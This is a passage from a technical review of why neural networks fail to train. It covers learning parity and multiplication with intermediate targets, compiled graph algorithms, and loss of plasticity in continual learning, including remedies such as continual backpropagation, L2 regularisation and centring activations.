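The reason is that each step has few candidates. Among 64 bits there are 2,016 pairs, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets of size 32. With bits written as ±1, if an intermediate result $x_m$ is the product of $x_a$ and $x_b$, then $x_m x_a x_b$ equals 1 on every example. For a wrong pair, the product is positive about as often as negative, so it averages to nearly zero. The gradient therefore raises the weights on the right pair.

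Kim and Suzuki also trained four versions of the model on 100,000 examples of 64 bits. The results for a subset of 32 bits were as follows:

- With only the final answer as a target, the loss stopped falling almost immediately at 0.5. The outputs were close to zero, the uninformed guess. Using several layers did not help.
- With intermediate targets but no teacher forcing, the network learned some early steps. Its errors then accumulated, and the final answer never improved.
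- With teacher forcing, it solved the problem.
- With a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable, it solved the problem without teacher forcing, one level of the tree at a time.

The intermediate targets make the task much easier, partly because they reveal most of the information about which bits are in the subset. Anyone who has them can find the subset by checking pairs. The model also has a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so it only has to learn which positions to combine. The experiment shows that gradient descent can learn a long calculation when it is given the steps, but does not show that it can discover them.

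*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves a similar result for the parity of a whole string rather than of a secret subset. A one-layer transformer learns this parity by gradient descent with chain of thought and teacher forcing.

### Multiplying four-digit numbers

The theorem about random targets does not apply to multiplication, which is a fixed function, but intermediate targets made a similar difference in one multiplication experiment. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with the digits reversed so that the units came first.

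| Training method | Layers | Products entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2 | under 1% |
| Answer only | 12 | under 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Answer plus running sums | 2 | 99% |

The third method, implicit chain of thought, starts with examples that include the written working and removes part of it after each pass through the data. By the end, the network is given only the two numbers and produces the answer directly, which the network trained on answers alone failed to learn. Both networks have the same architecture, so weights that solve the problem exist. The network trained on answers alone got only about 1% of its training examples right, so its failure was not overfitting.

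That network did get about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the first two digits and the last one early, and the third digit later, but never the four in between. To see why these are harder, number the digits of the factors a and b from the right, starting at 0. Digit k of the product depends on

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1},$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column. The digit is the remainder when $\hat c_k$ is divided by 10, and the new carry is the whole-number quotient. For 12 × 34, the successive values are 8, 10 and 4, which give 408. In a four-digit product, the first digit from the right depends on one pair of digits, but the fourth depends on ten.

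The losses on the middle digits stayed flat even though gradients from those digits still reached the network, so the gradients had not vanished. Bai and colleagues conclude that training was stuck in a local optimum. They saw no change through 60 passes over the data, but a very long plateau, like those in parity with few bits, would look the same.

The successful network computed products of digit pairs in its first layer and stored them at different positions in the sequence. Its second layer retrieved the products needed for each digit. Bai and colleagues could also read $\hat c_k$ from its internal activations much more accurately than from those of the failed network.

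This suggested the fourth method, which has no written steps. During training, extra linear outputs on two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that gather information from other positions) predict $\hat c_k$ for each digit. The loss becomes

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda L_{\text{running sum}},$$

where λ sets the weight of the additional term. This *auxiliary loss* raised the accuracy of the two-layer network from under 1% to 99%. It requires knowing in advance which intermediate quantity is useful, so it is a test of the explanation more than a general remedy.

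These results concern small transformers that must output the product without writing down intermediate steps. They do not show what current frontier models can do, because those models can write out their working or run a calculator.

Multiplication may not be inherently hard for networks. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the need to combine distant digits comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei placed the products of all pairs of binary digits on a two-dimensional grid, where long multiplication needs only information from neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for updating each cell from numbers of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers, up to 4,096 bits long.

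Besides the layout, this network had the digit products already in the grid and training examples that each showed one correct step of the calculation. Five other networks, including transformers, learned the single step perfectly from the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei also describes earlier work that raised the accuracy of transformers on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% through a careful combination of changes to training, such as reversing the digits and starting with short numbers. Changes to training can therefore solve multiplication at a fixed length without a new layout.

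### Algorithms compiled into weights

In most of these cases, someone could prove that good weights existed or find them by another training method. *Neural compilation* produces good weights directly by translating a program into them. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) applies it to graph attention networks, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates a list of numbers using information from its neighbours.

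A compiled version of Bellman–Ford, an algorithm for finding shortest paths, needs only four numbers per node: the distance from the start, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the path, and the node's own label. Attention selects the neighbour that gives the shortest total distance. A network with about 500 parameters can run the algorithm exactly, though its architecture was modified from the standard one to make the distances easier to track.

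They compared this with trained networks on Bellman–Ford and two ways of exploring a graph. Breadth-first search visits all neighbours of a node before going further, while depth-first search follows one path as far as possible before turning back. The table gives average accuracies on graphs larger than the training graphs.

| Algorithm | Trained with intermediate steps | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
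| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

Intermediate targets helped with parity and multiplication but not here. The first column mixes slightly different training settings, which lowers its figures for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford. The small differences between columns may therefore not mean much, but depth-first search did badly in both.

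Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that gradient descent learns algorithms best when many of their steps can run in parallel. Depth-first search seems to require many steps that each depend on the last. To rule out simpler explanations, they lengthened the training sequences for breadth-first search by making it visit one neighbour at a time, and the network still reached 92.9% accuracy. Giving the network simpler intermediate targets for depth-first search left its accuracy at 11.7%. These results are suggestive, but three algorithms are few for such a general claim.

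The failure on depth-first search also differs in kind from the failure on random parity. The network fit the task at the graph sizes used in training, reaching about 99%, but did not learn a procedure that works on larger graphs. Saldyt and Kambhampati describe compiled weights in detail only for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, so those weights do not directly establish that this architecture can run depth-first search at every size.

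Even the networks that performed well had not learned the compiled algorithms. Their attention resembled that of the compiled versions only in the first few steps, and they predicted the algorithm's later intermediate states poorly. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued training from compiled weights, gradient descent sometimes moved away from the correct solution, depending on the random order of the data.

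## Image classifiers and simulated robots that lose the ability to learn

In the cases so far, training went wrong on the network's first task. A network with *loss of plasticity* learns its first tasks well but gradually loses the ability to learn new ones, even if they are no harder.

Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data ruins performance on old data. If a network that can tell cats from dogs loses that ability while learning to tell ships from trucks, it has forgotten the first task but can still learn. Loss of plasticity would instead leave it unable to learn the second task, even if it still recognised cats and dogs.

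Psychologists saw signs of this in small networks in the early 2000s. They trained a network on some examples, then added more and continued training. Errors were higher on the examples added later, even after equal amounts of training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues recount this work in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024).

### Fitting new data and generalising from it

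A network that has lost plasticity may be unable to reach a low training error on new data, or it may fit the new data but do worse on unseen examples than a network that started from random weights.

Ash and Adams (2020) studied *warm starting*, which means continuing to train a network from its existing weights when more data arrives. This can save computation compared with training a new network on all the data. As Liu and Mou (2026) describe in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, the warm-started networks converged faster than the new ones but generalised worse. The optimiser could still lower the training loss, so the warm-started networks were still trainable, but their starting weights led them to a worse solution.

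### Thousands of pairs of image classes

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) introduces Continual ImageNet, a long sequence of tasks. In each task, the network learns to tell two ImageNet classes apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 classes can form about half a million pairs. Each pair has 1,200 training images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and 200 test images.

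The network had three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It made 250 passes through the training images for one pair, then moved on to the next with its weights carried over, except those into the two output units, which were reset to zero at each switch.

Test accuracy reached up to 88% on the early tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. By the 2,000th task, it had fallen close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers, at every learning rate Dohare and colleagues tried. The earlier version of their paper reported a decline from 89% to 77%.

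The network had enough capacity for the later tasks, since they were no harder on average than the early ones it had learned, and the training algorithm had not changed. Dohare and colleagues point out that only the starting weights differed. The network began the first task with small random weights and the 2,000th with the weights learned on the previous task.

The learning rate affects when the decline begins. The highest rate shown, 0.01, gave the best accuracy on the first two tasks, but accuracy then fell below that of the linear network. At lower rates, accuracy rose for a time before it fell. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) found a large loss of plasticity at a rate of 0.001 and none at 0.0001 in its own runs on Continual ImageNet, so a low rate may at least delay the problem.

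Dohare and colleagues also used MNIST digits, so that they could test many conditions with little computation. For each of 800 tasks, they chose a new random arrangement of the pixels and applied it to all 60,000 images. The network saw each image once and had to classify it before learning from it, so its accuracy depended on how fast it learned the new arrangement. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. In a shorter experiment of 150 tasks, the decline was worst in the narrowest networks, but even networks with 10,000 units per layer lost some plasticity.

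### A residual network that gains five classes at a time

Residual connections do not prevent loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They started with five classes and added five more at a time, making 200 passes through the data at each stage. The old classes stayed in the training data, so the experiment did not test forgetting.

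Accuracy falls as classes are added because the problem gets harder, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes at each stage. The network with carried-over weights was more accurate at first. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. They compare this drop in accuracy to the effect of removing batch normalisation.

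This experiment resembles warm starting, because at every stage the network has already trained on part of the data. The gap is in test accuracy, so some of it may come from worse generalisation rather than a failure to fit. Dohare and colleagues attribute the losses they studied largely to a declining ability to optimise, but they leave open whether a single mechanism causes both problems.

### A simulated ant that stops walking

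In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards, and its behaviour determines what data it sees. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints to move forward quickly and efficiently. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for such tasks.

In one version, the friction between the ant's feet and the floor changed every 2 million time steps. The ant did well until the first change and then did worse and worse. In another version, friction stayed constant, and performance rose for about 3 million steps before collapsing. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode.

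The task in the second version never changed, but the training data did, because an ant that walks differently gets into different situations. Dohare and colleagues interpret the collapse as both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the ant lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn one. Such experiments typically stop at 3 million steps, which may be why the problem is easy to miss.

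The optimiser, Adam, caused part of the failure because its standard settings allow very large updates when the gradient suddenly grows. Other settings made the failure less severe but did not prevent it.

### Inactive units, large weights and low effective rank

Dohare and colleagues measured three changes inside the networks as they lost plasticity. One was a rise in the number of inactive units. On the scrambled digits, up to 25% of the ReLU units were dead after 800 tasks at a learning rate of 0.01, and with Adam the share reached about 60% early on. In the residual network, the share of units active less than 1% of the time rose rapidly. In the network controlling the ant with constant friction, most units became dormant.

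The average size of the weights also grew steadily, both in the network that classified digits and in the one that controlled the simulated ant. Large weights can raise the condition number of the loss, which slows gradient descent.

The remaining change was a fall in *effective rank*, which measures how many independent directions a layer's activations use. Put the activations in a matrix with one row per example and one column per unit. The matrix has singular values $\sigma_k$, which give the strength of the activations along each independent direction. With $p_k=\sigma_k/\sum_j\sigma_j$,

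$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. When the effective rank is low, many units carry nearly the same information as others. The effective rank fell over successive tasks on the digits. A related measure, the number of directions that account for 99% of the total, fell in the residual network and in the simulated ant's network.

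These measurements don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout left all three at about the same levels as ordinary training, but plasticity declined faster. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, the network trained at the low learning rate kept its plasticity even though 48.6% of the units in its last hidden layer were dead.

### Dormant units in reinforcement learning

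Sokar and colleagues, who introduced the dormancy score, studied DQN, an algorithm that learns Atari games by estimating the future reward of each action. The share of dormant units rose throughout training. DQN's training targets include the network's own estimates, so they change as the network learns.

To test the effect of changing targets, Sokar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they reshuffled the labels during training, the number rose sharply at each shuffle. A DQN agent that learned from a fixed set of recorded games also accumulated dormant units, but it did not when its targets were also fixed. Changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause, and changing inputs matter less.

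Removing dormant units during training did not hurt the agent, which suggests that they contributed very little. A network with many dormant units still had trouble learning something new. When Sokar and colleagues trained one to imitate a good agent, its performance got worse, while a network with fresh random weights kept improving. The two networks differed in more than their dormant units, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dormancy. Making the layers two or four times wider improved DQN only slightly and left the share of dormant units about the same.

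Later experiments found a similar rise in dormancy in other settings. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) ran simulated robots under changing friction for 400 million steps. With plain Adam, dormancy rose faster after 200–300 million steps, as rewards fell. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found that dormancy in PPO agents rose from task to task in every setting with ReLUs. However, some dormancy is normal. Agents trained by evolutionary methods, which use no gradients, had a constant share of dormant units, about the same as in untrained networks of the same shape.

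### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps ordinary gradient descent and slowly replaces the least-used units. After each update, it carries out these steps in every hidden layer:

1. Add 1 to the age of every unit.
2. Update each unit's utility, a running average of its activity times the total size of its outgoing weights:
$$u_i\leftarrow 0.99\,u_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|,$$
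where $h_i$ is the unit's activation and $w_{ik}$ is its weight to unit k in the next layer.
3. Count the units whose age exceeds a maturity threshold, multiply the count by the replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
4. If the total exceeds 1, select the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtract 1 from the total.
5. Draw new incoming weights for that unit from the original random distribution, and set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

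The replacement rate is very small. The last hidden layer of the residual network has 512 units, so at a rate of 0.00001, about one unit is replaced every 200 updates.

A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so adding it does not change the network's output. Its incoming weights get no gradient until the outgoing weights change, which can happen immediately if the unit is active. The maturity threshold, 1,000 updates in the residual network, gives the unit time to learn. Without it, the algorithm would keep replacing the newest unit, because its utility starts at zero.

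A dead ReLU unit always outputs zero, so its utility decays and the algorithm soon replaces it. A saturated sigmoid unit that always outputs 1 could keep a high utility and avoid replacement, although it hardly learns. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the utility score is a heuristic.

Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in the residual network, which ended with an accuracy of 76.13% on all 100 classes. On the 5,000th task of Continual ImageNet, a network trained with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, while a network with fresh random weights needed about 125. The continually trained network's final accuracy was only slightly higher, so the main benefit over starting again was speed.

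It does not help on every changing task. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) added it to TD3, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, for simulated robots in continually changing environments. The combination generally did no better than TD3 alone, which the paper interprets as a sign that forgetting was the real obstacle.

### Smaller weights, added noise and unit resets

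L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If the penalty is λ/2 times that sum, each step of gradient descent becomes

$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\nabla L(w),$$

where η is the learning rate, so every weight shrinks slightly before the usual update. Shrink and Perturb, which Ash and Adams proposed for warm starting, also adds a little random noise to every weight. The table summarises how these methods did in the experiments by Dohare and colleagues.

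| Method | Continual ImageNet | CIFAR-100, five classes at a time | Scrambled digits | Ant with changing friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Fell to about the level of a linear network | – | Declined steadily | Collapsed |
| L2 regularisation | Maintained | Ended 5% below retraining | Declined less | Largely maintained |
| Shrink and Perturb | Maintained | Declined less | Almost no decline | About the same as L2 |
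| Continual backpropagation | Maintained, with the best accuracy | No loss | No decline | Little or no loss, combined with L2 |

The residual network's standard training already included L2, so its 5% loss appears in that row. On the digits, L2 and Shrink and Perturb worked only within a small range of settings and made the loss worse outside it. Shrink and Perturb almost stopped the decline even though the network's effective rank was lower than in ordinary training, another sign that low rank alone does not explain the loss.

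Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, checks all units at regular intervals and resets every unit whose dormancy score is at or below a threshold, giving it new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Unlike continual backpropagation, ReDo ignores the size of the outgoing weights and can reset many units at once. Performance collapsed when Sokar and colleagues instead reset random units or the most active ones.

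The two groups disagree about which method is better. On 17 Atari games, ReDo beat both L2 regularisation and periodic resets of an entire layer. When Sokar and colleagues replaced their own utility score with an earlier version of Dohare's, the results were similar or worse. But on the simulated ant, Dohare and colleagues found that ReDo combined with L2 did worse than L2 alone, although much better than standard PPO. They call their comparison preliminary. The two groups also used different learning algorithms and tasks, so neither result establishes which method is better overall.

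### Does gradient descent need a random component?

In Dohare and colleagues' experiments on Continual ImageNet, networks trained with L2 regularisation kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. L2 regularisation is gradient descent on a loss with an extra term, so this result contradicts their conclusion that sustained deep learning "requires a random, non-gradient component". The order of the training images was random, but it was also random for the networks that failed.

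One possible defence of the claim is that L2 did not work alone, because the output weights were also reset to zero at each task switch. That step isn't part of gradient descent, though it isn't random either. Liu and Mou repeatedly assigned new random labels to CIFAR-10 images without signalling the task switches to the network, and an 18-layer residual network with L2 kept an almost perfect training accuracy. A simpler network without residual connections lost accuracy as fast with L2 as with no regularisation.

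Some of Dohare and colleagues' other experiments fit the claim better. L2 slowed the decline on the digits but did not stop it. In the ant, it prevented the collapse only when it was so strong that the ant could not find better ways of walking. In Walker, another simulated robot, performance declined somewhat even with L2.

Some of these failures may occur because L2 can't always revive dead units. If a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer is dead, $w\cdot x+b$ is negative on all the data. If L2 shrinks w and b by the same factor, this preactivation moves closer to zero but never becomes positive, so the unit stays dead on the same data. L2 may still stop other units from dying, but on the digits the number of dead units kept rising under L2. Random noise can push a preactivation above zero.

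*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) introduced L2 Init, which can revive dead units without using random numbers after initialisation. It pulls each weight towards its initial value instead of zero, so a dead unit gradually returns to its starting weights, where it was probably active on some inputs. Networks trained with L2 Init lost significantly less plasticity than those trained with ordinary L2 regularisation.

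*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that combining L2 regularisation with layer normalisation was highly effective on artificial tasks and Atari games. Layer normalisation gives the preactivations in a layer a fixed mean and variance for each example, and adds no noise. A convolutional network in the study lost plasticity with layer normalisation alone, but not when L2 regularisation was added. That may help explain why Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalisation, used alone, made the loss of plasticity worse.

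*Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a method that resets the least useful individual weights, either to random values or to the mean of the initial distribution. Random replacement is one effective way to keep a network plastic, but the evidence does not show that it is necessary.

### Gradual change

Liu and Mou object that most experiments on plasticity change the task abruptly, which may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. Many real changes are gradual. The word "sick", for example, came to mean "cool" while people still used it for illness.

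They tested this with 5,120 MNIST images that received new random labels for each task. The network had four layers of 256 units. When the labels changed abruptly, training accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. Liu and Mou then changed the labels in small steps. If y is an image's old label, y′ its new one, and u a label that gives every class equal probability, the target at stage α is

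$$
\begin{aligned}
(1-2\alpha)\,y+2\alpha\,u &\quad\text{for }0\le\alpha\le\tfrac12,\\
(2\alpha-1)\,y'+(2-2\alpha)\,u &\quad\text{for }\tfrac12\le\alpha\le1.
\end{aligned}
$$

Smaller steps preserved more plasticity. Accuracy still declined with two steps per transition, though less than with an abrupt change. With 50 steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect and fewer units became dormant.

The gradual change may not be the only reason for this success. Halfway through each transition, every image has the same target, so the network has to stop distinguishing between images. This might partly erase the old task, much as a reset would. But Liu and Mou also largely preserved plasticity, including in small language networks, by replacing the old examples with new ones a few at a time, which involves no such midpoint.

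Liu and Mou also offer a theorem, which assumes that each small change turns the loss f(w) into f(Ww), where W is a matrix close to the identity. If the weights are close to a minimum and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate follows the minimum as it moves. The assumption about W guarantees that the new task has an equally good solution close to the old one. Random relabelling gives no such guarantee, so the theorem illustrates how gradual change could help but does not prove that it must.

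Networks can lose plasticity even when change is slow. The ant's performance collapsed under constant friction, without any task switch. Dohare and colleagues also tested a small network on lists of bits, some of which changed slowly, one at a time. Although the function that determined the correct answers never changed, the error eventually rose with all six activation functions they tried, and with ReLU and tanh it reached the level of a linear model. This network had only five hidden units and could not represent the whole function, so it had to keep adjusting as the inputs changed. Liu and Mou's digit network, in contrast, had enough capacity to fit every set of labels exactly.

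## Why units lose their gradient when the task changes

Dead units, large weights and low effective rank often accompany a loss of plasticity, but measuring them does not explain why a task switch would produce them. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (November 2026), Issa Nakatsuka and Masayoshi Kubo propose a four-stage mechanism. While a network learns a task, its output weights align with that task's labels. When the labels change, this alignment creates a gradient that lowers the units' preactivations. With asymmetric activation functions such as ReLU, the preactivations can sink far below zero. The activation derivative is small or zero there, so the units learn the new task slowly or not at all.

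Nakatsuka and Kubo's simplest experiments use a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and no normalisation. In each task, the network learns new random labels, drawn from ten classes, for the same 1,200 CIFAR-10 images. Random labels leave nothing to generalise, so the experiments measure only how quickly the network can fit them. The measure is online accuracy, which is the accuracy on each batch just before the network trains on it, averaged over the task.

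### How a task switch lowers preactivations

Consider a unit in the last hidden layer, with preactivation $z_n$ and activation $\sigma(z_n)$ on image n. During a task, the unit's outgoing weight to a class grows if the unit is active on that class's images. Nakatsuka and Kubo model the learned part of the weight to class c as

$$\kappa\sum_m\Big(y_{mc}-\frac1C\Big)\sigma(z_m),$$

where C is the number of classes, $y_{mc}$ is 1 if image m has label c and 0 otherwise, and κ measures how strongly the output weights align with the labels. They prove that if all classes are equally common, κ is positive whenever the loss is below log C, the loss from guessing. Any successful learning therefore creates some alignment.

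Now the labels change at random, while the network still confidently predicts the old ones. The gradient lowers the score of each image's old class, partly by reducing the activations that feed it. Averaged over all possible old and new labels, the contributions of other images to the outgoing weight cancel. The gradient with respect to $z_n$ is then proportional to

$$\kappa\Big(1-\frac1C\Big)\,\sigma(z_n)\,\sigma'(z_n).$$

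The activation appears because it determines how much image n strengthened the outgoing weight, and the slope appears because it determines how much of the error signal passes back through the unit.

A training step on one image also moves the unit's preactivation on the others. The weights change in proportion to the input $x_n$, so if μ is the mean input, the mean preactivation changes in proportion to $K_n=\mu\cdot x_n+1$, where the 1 comes from the bias. Adding up the images gives the core formula:

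$$S=\kappa\Big(1-\frac1C\Big)\sum_n K_n\,\sigma(z_n)\,\sigma'(z_n).$$

A positive S lowers the mean preactivation. If the inputs are never negative, as with raw pixel values or the outputs of a ReLU layer, every $K_n$ is at least 1, so a downward push from one image lowers the average preactivation over all images.

The formula assumes fixed activations, fully confident predictions and plain gradient descent. Nakatsuka and Kubo compared it with the full expected gradient in networks with one hidden layer. The formula gave the gradient's direction correctly for 90–100% of units with every activation function except leaky ReLU, for which it was right only about half the time after the first few tasks. It accounted for only 13–60% of the gradient's size. Still, 82–100% of the live units moved downwards in the first 200 updates after a task switch.

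Real labels depend on the images, which adds a second term to the gradient. In a convolutional network learning CIFAR-100 classes, that term was 7–12% as large as the part that does not depend on which image has which label. On Continual ImageNet, the long sequence of two-class tasks, it was about half as large as that part in the early tasks, so the random-label formula describes that case less well.

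### Why ReLU has no turning point

For ReLU, σ(z)σ′(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is never negative. Images that activate the unit therefore lower its preactivations, and images that do not activate it have no effect. Nothing in the formula raises the preactivations again, and the decrease stops only when no image activates the unit, at which point the unit is dead.

Other activation functions, such as ELU, have negative outputs for negative inputs. The product is then negative and pushes the preactivation back up. ELU outputs z when z is positive and $e^z-1$ otherwise. The table shows where the downward push reverses if preactivations follow a normal distribution and all $K_n$ are equal. The last column gives online accuracy over tasks 31–50 of the random-label experiment, where guessing gets 10%.

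| Activation | σ(z)σ′(z) below zero | Mean preactivation at which the push reverses | Late accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | None | 11.3% |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | 0.01z | 1.72 standard deviations below zero | 72.6% |
| ELU | $e^z(e^z-1)$ | 0.72, 2.75 or 10.7 standard deviations below zero, if one standard deviation is 1, 4 or 16 | 10.1% |
| Kunekune | Depends on the spread | About 1 standard deviation below zero | 95.7% |

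ELU has a turning point, but it moves to more negative means as the preactivations spread out. With a standard deviation of 16, the mean must fall to about −171 before the push reverses, and ELU passes almost no gradient there. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a turning point only if the standard deviation is below about 0.42. Its late accuracy was 11.6%.

Nakatsuka and Kubo designed the activation function kunekune to keep its derivative from vanishing. It has a curved section in the middle and a slope of 1 on both sides, and the width of the curved section follows the standard deviation of the unit's preactivations. The average slope at its turning point is 0.55, regardless of that standard deviation.

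The predicted push changes sign at these turning points, but training does not necessarily settle there. The theory also does not explain why the spread grows.

### Blocking the downward push

The change in a unit's mean preactivation m over one training step is

$$\Delta m=\Delta w\cdot\mu+w\cdot\Delta\mu+\Delta b.$$

The first term comes from the unit's own weights acting on the mean input, the second from changes in the layers below, and the third from the bias. Subtracting the mean from the inputs makes μ zero and removes the first term. Norton kept units alive in a similar way by centring Atari screens.

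In the random-label experiment, Nakatsuka and Kubo subtracted either the mean image or a running average of each hidden unit's output, or both. They also tried adding *bias suppression*, which resets the first layer's biases to zero after every update and steadily shrinks the second layer's.

| Change to the ReLU network | Accuracy, tasks 31–50 | Accuracy, tasks 181–200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | – |
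| Centred images | 11.3% | – |
| Centred hidden layers | 11.3% | – |
| Both centred | 98.6% | 63.0% |
| Both centred, with bias suppression | 98.5% | 99.0% |

The second hidden layer died when they centred only the images, and the first died when they centred only the hidden layers. Centring both seemed to solve the problem completely after 50 tasks, but accuracy later fell in all ten runs. When the images have a mean of zero, a first-layer unit's mean preactivation equals its bias, and these biases had kept falling.

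The result was similar for a convolutional network, which averaged 49.5% accuracy over tasks 21–30 with centring alone and 94.2% with bias suppression added. The treatment has to start early, because adding bias suppression to a network that had already deteriorated gave no reliable improvement. The network with both treatments still had a very high loss, which means its few mistakes were extremely confident.

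Blocking the push can also lower accuracy. When tasks alternated between five CIFAR-100 classes and one, the network with centring and bias suppression was 6–12 percentage points less accurate than the unmodified network on every five-class task from the third task on.

Nakatsuka and Kubo tested whether the spread of preactivations matters by capping the size of each unit's incoming weights at its value after the first task. On random labels, the cap raised ELU's late accuracy from 10.1% to 86.0% but left ReLU at 11.3%. The theory predicts this difference, because limiting the spread can keep ELU's turning point shallow but cannot give ReLU a turning point.

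### Changing only the slope

As a unit's preactivations sink, its output and its activation derivative both change, so either change could slow learning. Nakatsuka and Kubo separated the two effects by giving a network the activation derivatives of an earlier or later version of itself without changing its predictions.

Suppose a unit's preactivation on an image is $z_0$ in the network that receives the new slope and $z_d$ in the donor. With $o=z_d-z_0$, the modified unit outputs

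$$\tilde\sigma(z)=\sigma(z_0)+\sigma(z+o)-\sigma(z_0+o).$$

At the moment of the swap, z equals $z_0$. The last two terms cancel, so the output is still $\sigma(z_0)$, but the slope is now $\sigma'(z_d)$. The swap changes only the gradient and leaves the weights, predictions and loss the same.

| Tasks | Activation | Early slopes put into the deteriorated network | Deteriorated slopes put into the early network |
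|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random labels | ELU | +46.7 points | −67.9 points |
| MNIST, random labels | ELU | +76.0 | −25.9 |
| CIFAR-100, real labels | ReLU | +21.3 | −6.0 |
| Continual ImageNet | ReLU | +15.7 | −21.2 |
| MNIST, rearranged pixels | ReLU | −3.4 | −12.5 |

The numbers are changes in online accuracy on the next task. To test whether the restored slopes helped only by producing larger steps, Nakatsuka and Kubo raised the learning rate in the first three settings to match either the larger gradients or the larger weight changes. The networks with higher learning rates remained 14 to 80 points less accurate than the ones with restored slopes.

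Swapping in the early slopes gives strong evidence that the loss of slope impairs learning, because it changes the suspected cause directly. It does not show that slope is the whole problem. The early slopes recovered only about 55% of the lost accuracy on Continual ImageNet, and they slightly worsened performance on the next task with the rearranged digits. The swap also keeps affecting the unit during later training, because the unit continues along the donor's part of the activation curve.

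### Continual ImageNet and the failed predictions

Nakatsuka and Kubo also ran 500 tasks of Continual ImageNet and 500 of MNIST digits with rearranged pixels. They compared each network with one that started the same task from fresh random weights. The unmodified network's accuracy on Continual ImageNet fell from 81.8% in tasks 11–60 to 54.9% in the last 50. The table gives each network's average accuracy over all tasks and, in brackets, its lead over a fresh network near the end, in percentage points. A negative lead means the network had lost plasticity.

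| Method | Continual ImageNet | Rearranged digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% (−28.2) | 78.8% (−8.1) |
| Centring and bias suppression | 91.7% (+7.7) | 84.7% (−1.7) |
| Kunekune | 90.3% (+2.1) | 85.0% (−2.0) |
| L2 regularisation | 87.2% (+6.9) | 87.7% (+4.3) |
| L2 Init | 89.3% (+7.6) | 88.4% (+4.6) |

Centring and kunekune removed the loss of plasticity on Continual ImageNet and about three quarters of it on the digits. Centring worked equally well on Continual ImageNet without bias suppression, so the evidence that biases need separate treatment comes only from the random-label experiments. On the digits, L2 regularisation and L2 Init, which pulls weights towards their initial values, did better than either centring or kunekune. Something other than sinking preactivations probably contributes to the loss of plasticity there.

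Nakatsuka and Kubo recorded predictions before running their experiments, and several were wrong. They expected the cap on weights to help ELU but not ReLU, regardless of the labels, but with real labels it made ELU 2 points worse. They also expected a network with layer normalisation to keep losing plasticity on Continual ImageNet if they centred its inputs but left its biases free, but it showed no clear loss. Four of their eight predictions for a small image transformer were also wrong.

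The evidence for the first stage is also weaker than for the others, because it comes from the derivation and from observation. When Nakatsuka and Kubo removed the average output error from the signal sent back to the hidden layers, a centred network no longer had a temporary delay at an early task switch. But the same change lowered an unmodified network's accuracy on the second Continual ImageNet task by 21 points.

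### Do dead units cause the loss?

A network whose units are all dead cannot learn, but the share of dead units is a poor indicator of how much plasticity a network has lost.

| Network | Tasks | Dead units after 500 tasks | Lead over a fresh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, learning rate 0.001 | Continual ImageNet | 90.0% of last hidden layer | −28.2 points |
| Unmodified, learning rate 0.0001 | Continual ImageNet | 48.6% of last hidden layer | +4.1 |
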